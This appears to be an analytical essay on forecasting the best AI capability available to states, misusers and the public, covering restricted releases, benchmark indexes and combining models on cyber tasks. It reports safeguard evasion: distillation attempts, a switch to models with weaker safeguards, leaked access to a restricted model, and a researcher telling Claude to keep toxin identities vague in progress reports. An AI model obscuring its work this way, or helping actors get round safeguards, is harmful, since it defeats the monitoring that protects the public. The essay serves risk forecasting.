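A state with capable domestic models might still use a foreign one because it is better, or because individual operators prefer it. Chinese developers' behaviour suggests that quality is at least part of the reason. They have worked hard to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, in which one model trains on another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to an operation by Alibaba. It also reports that staff at Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, tried to extract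 cyber skills from Fable and gave up after its safeguards spoiled the results. Although they could send Fable requests, their effective access to its cyber skills was poor. They switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

Distillation can also bring capabilities to people who have no access to the original model. Anthropic found in its own research that training a model on a leading model's answers can help it gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the answers contain little about those subjects. The original's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, but according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers distillation a minor commercial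 threat and worries more about dangerous abilities spreading without restrictions.

A state is rarely limited by skill or money, and for most work refusals don't stop it because it can use a domestic model. The risk of detection limits its use of foreign models, because the company that runs a model can read the work. Anthropic, for example, published the Russian operation's targets, its tools and one operator's online name. In another case, a researcher who was redesigning toxins for a national programme told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. A state therefore has good reason to do its most sensitive work with a domestic or open-weight model, even a weaker one. Threat reports are likely to contain more of its routine operations than its most secret ones, and a forecaster should use a different accessible set for each.

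A state that stole a closed model's weights would avoid this trade-off, because it could run the model in private. The thefts in Anthropic's September report were of customers' keys, and the company found no breach of its own systems in those cases. A successful theft of weights might stay secret, however, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. A cautious forecast would assume that the most capable states could have access to any model, even an unreleased one.

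### Restricted release

Restricted release gives some actors a model months before others. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 under Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected technology companies and critical infrastructure operators use it to find and fix software flaws. Amodei has said that the company planned to release Mythos in February and delayed broad access by four months to build safeguards. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the June export controls made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the preview's successor. The US government had lifted the controls by 30 June, but Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved US organisations.

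The best Anthropic model within reach therefore depended on the user and the month:

| Period in 2026 | Selected US cyber partner | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| From April | Mythos Preview | An Opus model |
| During the June export controls | An earlier model | An Opus model |
| After the controls ended | Mythos 5, if approved | Fable 5 |

A forecast that used Mythos Preview's launch date for everyone would have been right for the selected partners but too early for the public. People Anthropic had barred altogether would not have gained directly from any of these releases, though they might have benefited later if other developers copied Fable. Restricting a model makes such copying harder. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were not open to the public.

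With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI restricted only the strongest cyber functions. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI considered Astra much more capable at cyber tasks than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was being especially cautious after the Hugging Face breach. Subscribers nominally have access to a model that meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, but if the protections on the public version work, their best available model for an advanced attack may be an older or weaker one from another company. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had crossed the threshold therefore shows when its trusted testers had access to that level of capability, but doesn't establish that subscribers have it too.

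This pattern may become more common. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, argues that new models will increasingly go first to the US government, then to trusted defenders, and then to customers who pass strict identity checks. Most other people would wait months and then use the models through limited products. He expects the public to get nearly unrestricted access only once the next generation has started through the same stages. If he is right, the public's crossing date could come a whole model generation after the date for vetted users. He bases this prediction largely on Mythos and on Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for limited access to its cyber models. Competition could push companies to release models sooner.

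Vetting can also fail. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by The Next Web, a small group that collects information about unreleased models began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and it reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The evidence that the group gained access is fairly strong, though Anthropic's statement did not confirm it.

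Each vetted organisation adds staff, contractors and suppliers who might let someone else in. As a hypothetical example, if 50 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. A restricted model may therefore reach a few outsiders long before its public release. Leaks to people who intend harm matter most. The Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model failed to get access, while the group that reached Mythos Preview seems to have been curious rather than malicious. Two cases are too few to say how well vetting works against a determined misuser.

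Intruders who gain access to a hosted model, as in the leak Bloomberg reported, can use it only until the company cuts off their access. If they stole the weights, they could keep using the model indefinitely.

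## Turning many developers' scores into one best-so-far series

Once a forecaster knows which models an actor can use and when, the next job is to reduce that list to one number for each date. This takes five steps:

1. List every model that might be the best, with its developer, its release date and its type of access.
2. Put the models' scores on one scale.
3. Decide what to do about models that lack scores.
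4. For each date, take the highest score among the models the actor could use that day.
5. Estimate how far that highest score might be from the truth.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convenient series because it covers hundreds of models from many developers. It measures general ability, so it is only a proxy for a dangerous skill, but Epoch AI also publishes a version for cyber skills.

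### The formula and the list

If C_i is the score of model i, the best-available capability at time t is:

M(t) = the maximum of C_i over all models i accessible at time t

To calculate M for a particular actor, the forecaster needs the dates when the actor gains and loses access to each model. M can fall when a developer withdraws a closed model. Developers can't withdraw published weights, so for an actor able to run open-weight models, M can't fall below the score of the best one released so far.

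The export controls of June 2026 caused a small fall of this kind. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scores 162.5. When Anthropic had to withdraw it, the best model still available to the public was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7, so M fell by less than a point. M recovered once Anthropic restored access, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists among the company's announcements. A series covering only Anthropic's models would have fallen almost five points, to Claude Opus 4.8 at 157.7. If every closed model had become unavailable in late June, M would have dropped to about 152, the score of the open-weight GLM-5.2.

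A running maximum, which keeps the best score ever reached, ignores such falls. It crosses a threshold on the same day as M, when the first accessible model reaches it, but only M shows whether the actor still has that capability a month later.

Epoch AI's table of models gives OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. A series that used the earlier date would count o3 as publicly available almost four months too soon. The table also labels each model's access, for example as open weights, API access or unreleased. A forecaster still has to add any vetting and regional limits, since a model with API access may be open to anyone with a bank card or only to a few approved companies.

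Epoch AI's *Use this data* provides the benchmark results free, with an example script that tracks the best model on a benchmark over time. Adding the two access dates to such a script makes it track M for a particular actor instead of general progress.

### One scale for models that took different tests

Developers and testers rarely run every model on the same benchmarks, and they stop using benchmarks that have become too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the ECI. The method resembles item response theory, a technique for comparing students who sat different exams. It estimates a capability C for each AI model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark.

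expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

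These curves make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. The formula predicts that a model with an ECI of 150 will score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. If one model had taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, and another had taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%, both would therefore come out at about 150. The comparison depends on other models having taken both tests, or a chain of overlapping ones, because their results fix the two curves relative to each other. (In practice a model needs at least four usable scores to get an ECI.)

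Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and reports each model's average estimate with a 90% interval. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two have no interval and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The calculation uses only test scores, not which company made a model, when, or with how much computing power.

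Some scores need adjusting first. A model that guesses on a four-choice test will get about 25% right, so 25% should count as zero, and a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. Scores also need correcting when faulty questions lower the highest score a model can get. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers. A perfect model could score at most about 57%, so a raw 40% counts as 70%. The index currently combines 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models.

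The value of a point is less certain. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of each step rests on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. The objection is sound, and it matters when a forecaster converts points into months. It matters less for taking a maximum, which requires only that the models be in the right order, because stretching the scale doesn't change the order.

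### The cyber version

The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, using much the same method. The benchmarks include capture-the-flag exercises, simulated networks that a model must take over step by step, and collections of real software flaws that it must exploit. The scores came from public leaderboards, the developers' own reports and, for the UK AI Security Institute's tests, values read off published charts.

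These sources count success differently. Most use the success rate of a single attempt, but a test on 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) allows eight attempts, and OpenAI's tests on simulated networks allow sixteen. The method still works, because extra attempts make a test easier and lower its estimated difficulty. It would give wrong results if some models got more attempts than others on the same test. OpenAI changed the set-up of its capture-the-flag test between o3 and GPT-5, so the researchers kept the old and new results separate.

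They also lowered the ceilings of two benchmarks:

- CyberGym asks a model to crash programs by using 1,507 known flaws. About 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, so the researchers set the maximum at 95%.
- ExploitGym asks a model to use each of 898 flaws to run code of its own choosing. Its creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this, so the researchers set the maximum at 65%, or about 584 flaws. A model that exploits 292 of them therefore scores 50%, although it has succeeded on only a third of the whole set.

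If a ceiling is too high, the best models look closer together than they are, because their scores all stall near a limit that the formula counts as real difficulty. The researchers found that any ExploitGym ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. They were less confident about CyberGym, where they suspected the best models had essentially reached the highest possible score.

Saturation also makes capability estimates less precise. Solving the formula for C gives C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α, where s is the score. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.2 ECI points, while going from 98% to 99% adds more than three. A single faulty question can therefore greatly change the estimate for a model near the top, and M depends on those models.

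Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, but cyber benchmarks can saturate faster. In June the researchers listed ExploitBench, a set of flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, among the new benchmarks that still had room for higher scores. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it, according to a copy of OpenAI's results in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which is about 65% of the achievable maximum if OpenAI ran the test as its creators did. These results came from a version without the released product's safeguards, so they would be too high for a series tracking the capability available to ordinary subscribers.

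Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview had test results, an early internal checkpoint (a copy saved during development) and the model that Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April. The early version scored very close to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model that spring, and some people who had seen its results concluded that Mythos was nothing special. The April version was much stronger, about seven months ahead of trend by Epoch AI's estimate. A forecaster should therefore list the two separately and enter the April version from 7 April, as available only to selected partners.

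The Cyber-ECI mostly measures how well models exploit flaws they have been told about. The researchers found no unsaturated test of how well models find flaws in source code, and real-world counts of flaws are hard to interpret. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations ran 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after the partners gained access to Mythos Preview. But the programme came with up to $100 million of free use, so more searching may explain much of the rise. A threshold that requires both finding and exploiting flaws needs more evidence than this index provides.

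Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a newer version of the index that fits 34 extra cyber benchmarks together with the general ones. This version is scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so you can't tell from its slope whether cyber skills are improving faster than general ability. A sudden jump by one model would still be visible.

### Models without scores

Leaving a model out can lower M but can't raise it, because M is the highest score among the models included. New or restricted models are the most likely to be missing and also the most likely to be the best. For instance, the general ECI data of September 2026 have no entry for Mythos Preview. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* notes that outsiders couldn't independently evaluate the restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic claimed in its launch announcement had the strongest cyber capabilities of any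 model.

If a model has no score, the score of a closely related model can serve as a minimum. According to The Decoder, Fable 5 uses the same base model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. If those safeguards only reduce what the model will do, Mythos 5 should be at least as capable, and Fable 5's score of 162.5 is a reasonable minimum for it. Where no closely related model exists, the forecaster can use the score of the developer's previous model, with a wide interval, and calculate M both with and without the unscored model. If M passes the threshold only when that model is included, the forecaster should state that the crossing date depends on a guess.

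Developers' internal indexes are a poor way to fill gaps. A set of online notes, also titled *Epoch AI*, reports that Anthropic adapted the ECI's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results link the private tests to the public ones, so scores from the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

Some results come in a form the method can't use. The UK AI Security Institute reported that the April version of Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The Cyber-ECI uses the average number of steps completed, which the institute did not give for that model, so Epoch AI had to leave the result out. The omission probably made the strongest model look slightly weaker than it was.

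### The record-setters since GPT-4

Each model in the following series had the highest general ECI score of any model in the index when it was released. The data predate GPT-6 Astra.

| Released | Model | Developer | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
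| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | fixed |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 |
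| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | fixed |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
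| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The top model changed 17 times after GPT-4, and nine of those changes were to a different company. OpenAI set 13 of the 18 records, Anthropic three and Google two. GPT-4 led for 352 days. By Epoch AI's count, o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days, and the median lead for the models after GPT-4 was about seven weeks. A forecaster who updates the series once a year will therefore miss several leaders.

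Many of the steps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points and Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, but each model's interval is about six points wide. The order of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro has already switched back and forth. In June, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken the lead by 161 to 160. In Epoch AI's analysis of how long each model led, which uses data to June, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. Fable 5 was ahead again in the September data.

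Scores move like this because each new model or benchmark changes the joint estimate, even for models whose own results stay the same. A forecaster should therefore recalculate the whole series from one version of the data instead of adding new scores to old ones, and save that version.

### Errors that make the series too low

Refusals can lower a model's test score. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a test question sent through the API, which most evaluators used, the model returned no answer. The evaluator could then count the task as a failure or send it to the older Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, recorded refusals and fallbacks on 9% of the tasks in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and on about 8% of the tasks across its whole index.

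How much refusals lower a model's ECI depends on the benchmark. Suppose a model would solve half of a test's tasks, but its safeguards block 8% of all the tasks, easy and hard alike, and the evaluator counts these as failures. The model then scores 46%. This lowers its estimated ECI by about two points if the test has WeirdML's slope, and by less than one if it has ARC-AGI's. Refusals lower scores more on tests of dangerous skills. In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that refusals remained frequent on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity.

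A score that includes refusals is right for a member of the public who can't get round the safeguards, but too low for a vetted tester or someone with a working jailbreak. If an evaluator publishes only that score or only the score without refusals, the forecaster has to guess the other.

Poor hosting can also lower scores. Several companies run open-weight models for customers, and some may use compressed copies or settings that reduce quality. Epoch AI deals with this by taking the highest score on each benchmark across hosts and settings, such as how long the model reasons. A misuser who can choose among hosts would also want the best one.

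Weak elicitation, where a test fails to draw out a model's full ability, is harder to correct. Epoch AI runs its own tests with consistent settings for every model, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't give each model the harness that suits it best. The series may be well below what a skilled group could get from the same models, given how much a better harness helped in the UK AI Security Institute's comparison.

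### Errors that make the series too high

Developers can choose which results to publish, and they can tune models for well-known tests. Epoch AI acknowledges both problems. It reduces the first by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which include unfavorable results. It also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models. If so, the best open-weight score is inflated more than the best closed one, and M is most overstated for people who can use only open models.

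Contamination, in which a model has seen test questions or answers during training, has the same effect. In one table, GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version labelled June–August 2026. Astra may have learnt from published work on the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder. The best check is to test models on flaws that became public after their training ended. Contamination matters more for M than for an average, because one inflated score can set a record that stands until a genuinely better model passes it.

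Even without any such problem, the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true best, a bias called the winner's curse. Suppose five models all have a true score of 150, and each measured score has a standard error of 2. The highest of the five errors averages 1.16 standard errors, so the expected best score is about 152.3. If capability is rising by 15 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024, the extra 2.3 points would make the best score appear to cross a threshold almost two months early.

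The expected excess depends on how many models are close to the lead. With ten equal models, it is about three points. If only two models are in contention and one is truly six points better, it is close to zero, because the weaker one rarely scores higher.

The September 2026 data resemble the crowded case. Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are within 1.5 points of one another, and their intervals imply standard errors of a little under 2 points. If all four were equally capable and their errors independent, the highest score would be almost two points too high on average, which is more than Fable 5's lead. The true excess is probably smaller, because the models share many benchmarks, and a faulty benchmark that moves all four scores together doesn't affect which one is highest.

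Taking each model's best result across hosts and settings adds a smaller error of the same kind. If two hosts run the same model equally well and each result has a standard error of two percentage points, the better result will be about one point too high on average. That bias may be worth accepting to avoid relying on a badly hosted test, but it is larger for a model that testers have run many times.

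### Correcting the highest score

One way to correct the winner's curse is to simulate it. The forecaster draws a random score for each model from its estimated distribution, notes the highest, and repeats this many times. The average of these maximums is a worse estimate of the best score than the highest measured score, because the measured scores already contain luck and each draw adds more. For the five equal models, the average would be about 153.3, compared with the original 152.3 and the true 150.

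In the simulation, an extra round of noise raises the maximum by about one point. Subtracting that from 152.3 leaves a little over 151. This correction removes only about two-fifths of the excess, because the simulation starts from scores that luck has already spread out.

A better correction moves each score towards what the forecaster would have expected before the test, and then draws random values around the corrected score. Suppose models released around the same time have true scores centred on 158, with a standard deviation of 3, and a new model measures 162 with a standard error of 2. The forecaster keeps 3² / (3² + 2²), or about 69%, of the 4-point difference, so the corrected score is about 160.8. The ECI doesn't do this, since Epoch AI assumes in advance that every capability level in a very wide range is equally likely.

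A drawback of this correction is that it also lowers the scores of models that really are far better than expected, as the April version of Mythos Preview seems to have been on cyber tests. More testing reduces the problem. If the new model's standard error were 1 instead of 2, the share to keep would be 90% and the corrected score 161.6, so the correction would keep most of a real leap that appears on many benchmarks.

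The forecaster can then sample all the corrected scores, say, 1,000 times, apply the access dates and take the maximum for each date, which gives 1,000 versions of M. Each sample should draw all the scores together from the same joint estimate, so that errors shared between models stay shared. If 300 versions have reached the threshold by March and 800 by June, the estimated probability that the actor's best model has reached it is 30% by March and 80% by June.

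## Uneven abilities and the best model for each subtask

In the series M, each actor uses one model at a time, but someone who gives different parts of a job to different models may do better, as in the example of Birch's two models. The gain is large in a simple calculation but has usually been smaller where researchers have measured it. Some of the apparent benefit of using several models came from making several attempts.

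### Jagged profiles

A model's capability profile is the list of its success rates on the separate skills that a job needs. The profile is jagged if the model does well on some skills and badly on others that look no harder. The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment with management consultants who used GPT-4. On tasks within the model's ability, the consultants who had it completed more work, faster and to a higher standard. On a task beyond its ability, they did worse with it, by 19 percentage points on average according to MIT Sloan. The researchers called the boundary jagged because tasks that seemed alike fell on opposite sides of it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the weak spots as local and opaque, so a model's value depends partly on whether its users can find where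 it is reliable.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied one model's uneven abilities. For a misuser with several models, combining two of them helps only if each is better than the other at something the job requires. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence up to July, lists reliability over long tasks and genuine novelty among the things people still do better than AI. If every model tends to become unreliable during a long operation, choosing among them doesn't solve the problem.

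### Composite capability

Composite capability is the capability someone reaches by using, for each subtask, whichever accessible model is best at it. Best-available capability allows only one model for the whole job. Suppose a job has three subtasks that must succeed in sequence, and two models have these chances of completing each one, given that the earlier ones worked:

| Subtask | Model A | Model B | Better model |
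|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 (A) |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 (B) |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 (A) |
| Whole chain | 29% | 32% | 65% |

Model A completes the chain of three subtasks 29% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8), and model B completes it 32% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7). The best-available capability, measured by the best single model, is therefore 32%. Using A for the first and third subtasks and B for the second raises the success rate to 65% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8), about twice as high, because each model is good at the subtask the other is bad at.

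The composite can't be worse than the best single model under these rules. Its success rate on each subtask is at least as high as that model's, so the product of its three rates is too.

The same is true of the weakest subtask, which matters when a threshold requires several skills at once. Write p(i, j) for the success rate of model i on subtask j. The claim is:

the lowest, over subtasks, of the best model's rate ≥ the highest, over models, of that model's lowest rate

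To prove it, let m be the model whose lowest rate is highest, and let v be that lowest rate. On every subtask, the best model's rate is at least m's, which is at least v. The composite uses the best model on each subtask, so its lowest rate is also at least v. In the example, A's lowest rate is 0.4 and B's is 0.5, so v is 0.5, while the composite's lowest rate is 0.8.

The two sides are equal when there is a subtask where m scores v and no other model scores higher. Adding models that are good at other subtasks then doesn't improve the composite on its weakest one. For example, if no model beat B's rate of 0.5 on the first subtask, the composite would be limited to 0.5 on that subtask, however good the other models were at the second and third.

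### Assumptions behind the 65%

The calculation assumes that work passes between models without loss. The 65% plan needs two transfers, from A to B and back to A. If each transfer goes through intact with probability h, the plan succeeds 0.648 × h² of the time. If the user lets B finish the job instead, only one transfer is needed and the success rate is 0.567 × h. This is the better choice if h is below 0.875, and it beats using B alone if h is above about 0.56. A modest loss at each transfer would reduce the gain substantially without removing it. Code and text pass easily between models, but a half-finished intrusion, with its open connections and record of what the attacker has tried, is probably harder to hand over.

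It also assumes that the user knows which model is best at each subtask. Someone who chose at random for each subtask would succeed about 34% of the time, barely more than with B alone. Someone who always chose the wrong model would succeed 14% of the time.

The third assumption concerns shared failures. A user who can tell that a subtask has failed can try the other model. If A and B fail independently, trying both raises the success rates on the three subtasks to 95%, 94% and 94%, and the chain succeeds 84% of the time. If the weaker model on each subtask succeeds only where the stronger one would have, the chain still succeeds 65% of the time.

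Multiplying the rates also assumes that success at one stage is independent of success at the next. If the same targets are difficult at every stage, the success rates for the whole chain all rise, to as much as 40% for A, 50% for B and 80% for the composite. At those upper limits, the composite succeeds 1.6 times as often as the best single model, instead of twice as often.

Measurement error also inflates the composite, because the winner's curse applies at every subtask. Suppose two models each truly succeed 60% of the time on each of three subtasks, so any choice of models completes the whole chain 21.6% of the time. If each measured rate has a standard error of five points, the better of the two measured rates is almost three points too high on average. A composite uses the better rate three times and comes out at nearly 25%, overstating the true rate by about 15%. Taking the better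 of the two models' results for the whole chain overstates that rate by about 8%.

The composite also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the job. Splitting a subtask in two adds a chance to switch models, so it can raise the composite but never lower it. A forecaster who keeps splitting can make almost any collection of models look dangerous, so they should settle the list of subtasks before looking at the scores.

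### Several models or several attempts

Many benchmark reports give a union, the share of tasks that at least one of several models solved. The union is an unreliable estimate of what a person could do with all of them, because a union of ten models uses ten attempts at each task, and one model would also solve more tasks with ten attempts.

Models can seem to complement each other simply because a group gets more attempts than a single model. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks in a 100-task test and no chance on the rest. One run solves about 25 tasks, and a second run brings the total to about 37. If an analyst believed the second run came from a different model, the two would seem to complement each other well, although their abilities are identical. A fair comparison gives the best single model as many attempts as the group had in total, or the same budget.

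Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the hardest tier of FrontierMath's math problems each solved six, but not the same six, so together they solved eight.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) compared single runs with pooled runs on 290 problems from the benchmark's three easier tiers. The best single run solved 29%. All 127 runs that Epoch AI had collected, by models from several developers, together solved 165 problems, or 57%. But 32 runs of GPT-5 alone reached 46%, so repeating one model accounts for 17 of the 28 extra points. More repetition would have added little. Going from 16 to 32 runs gained 1.5 points, and GPT-5 solved none of ten unsolved problems in 100 more attempts at each. With an equal number of attempts, the mixture of models was therefore probably about ten points ahead of GPT-5.

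Half of those ten points came from 14 problems that only ChatGPT Agent solved, and it was the only model in the collection that could search the web. A better harness for GPT-5 might have closed part of the gap. Epoch AI noted that at least two of its six groups of runs had solved 140 of the 165 problems, and concluded that models from different developers don't have very different skills. That conclusion now looks less secure because the errors Epoch AI later found in these tiers limit the achievable score to about 57%, the same as the union. If the models had together solved nearly every solvable problem, heavy overlap was unavoidable, and the test could not have shown how much they differ on harder problems.

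Cybersecurity studies often don't control for the number of attempts. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked eleven models to reproduce 1,507 known software flaws. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 17.9%, while at least one model succeeded on 27.2%. They also ran GPT-4.1 in four different harnesses. The harnesses had similar success rates, but at least one succeeded on 18.4% of the flaws, almost double the rate of the best harness. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of complementary abilities. That may be right, but some of the gain could come from making four attempts instead of one.

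Later benchmarks differ on how much a plain retry helps. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent exploited 11.7% of 20 test programs in one attempt and 25% in three. But *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that fail a task once fail it again in the overwhelming majority of cases, unless they get feedback on what went wrong. The value of another attempt varies with the task and the agent, so a forecaster can't apply one standard discount to every union.

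*ExploitGym* (2026) tested two leading models on 898 software flaws, giving each model one attempt of up to two hours per flaw. The flaws were in ordinary programs, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, and the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system.

| Flaws exploited | Programs | Browser | Kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
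| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| Better model for each kind | 107 | 38 | 22 | 167 |
| Either model | – | – | – | 186 |

Mythos Preview was much better overall, but GPT-5.5 exploited almost twice as many kernel flaws. A user who knew only this would send kernel work to GPT-5.5 and everything else to Mythos Preview, and would gain ten exploits, or 6%. To get all 186 exploits, the user would have to run both models on every flaw, which doubles the attempts. Allowing more time helped more than adding another model. When the researchers included runs of up to six hours by Mythos Preview and the much weaker Claude Opus 4.6, the number of flaws exploited by at least one model rose from 190 to 239. The comparison is unequal because six hours was three times the earlier limit, but it suggests that Mythos Preview could have exploited some of the flaws GPT-5.5 added if it had had more time.

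The kernel result also depends on small numbers, so the lead of 22 to 12, from one attempt each, could partly be luck. But it persisted when the researchers turned standard security protections back on and repeated the successful tasks. GPT-5.5 then exploited eight kernel flaws and Mythos Preview exploited three.

These totals apply to people with vetted access to both companies' models, because the researchers worked under programmes that switch off some safeguards. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit. Researchers have warned that testing safeguarded models separately can miss risks that arise when someone uses several of them.

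The cleanest test of mixing comes from XBOW, a company whose software looks for weaknesses in its customers' websites by attacking them. Ziegler (2025), in *Agents Built From Alloys*, describes an agent that switches at random between two models as it works on a single task, with each model continuing from the other's steps. He compared combinations of two agents, so every combination had two attempts:

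- Two agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 46.4% of the tasks.
- Two agents running Claude Sonnet 4 solved 57.5%.
- One agent of each kind solved 57.2%.
- Two agents that mixed both models solved 68.8%.

Running the two models side by side was no better than giving Sonnet both attempts, but switching between them within a task gained about 11 points. This pattern is expected from the chain example, because a task that needs several ideas can draw some from each model. The gain also suggests that these models could take over each other's unfinished work without much loss.

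When Ziegler mixed two models from the same company, the gain disappeared, and the mixture did no better than the average of the two. A much weaker partner could also lower the mixture's performance. Ziegler's company ran the test on its own tasks, though it published the data. SWE-bench (2025), a benchmark of real programming problems, found a similar effect outside security. An agent that alternated between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 66.6% of 500 problems, more than either model alone, but combinations with Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no particular improvement.

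### Models that fail together

The difference between companies' models may be shrinking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one set of 14,042 questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

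Models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy was more strongly associated with agreement. On the first set, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 more points of agreement, compared with about two for sharing a developer. The most accurate models made similar mistakes even when they had different developers and designs. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the companies have announced no connection. A list of models from many developers may therefore be less varied than it appears.

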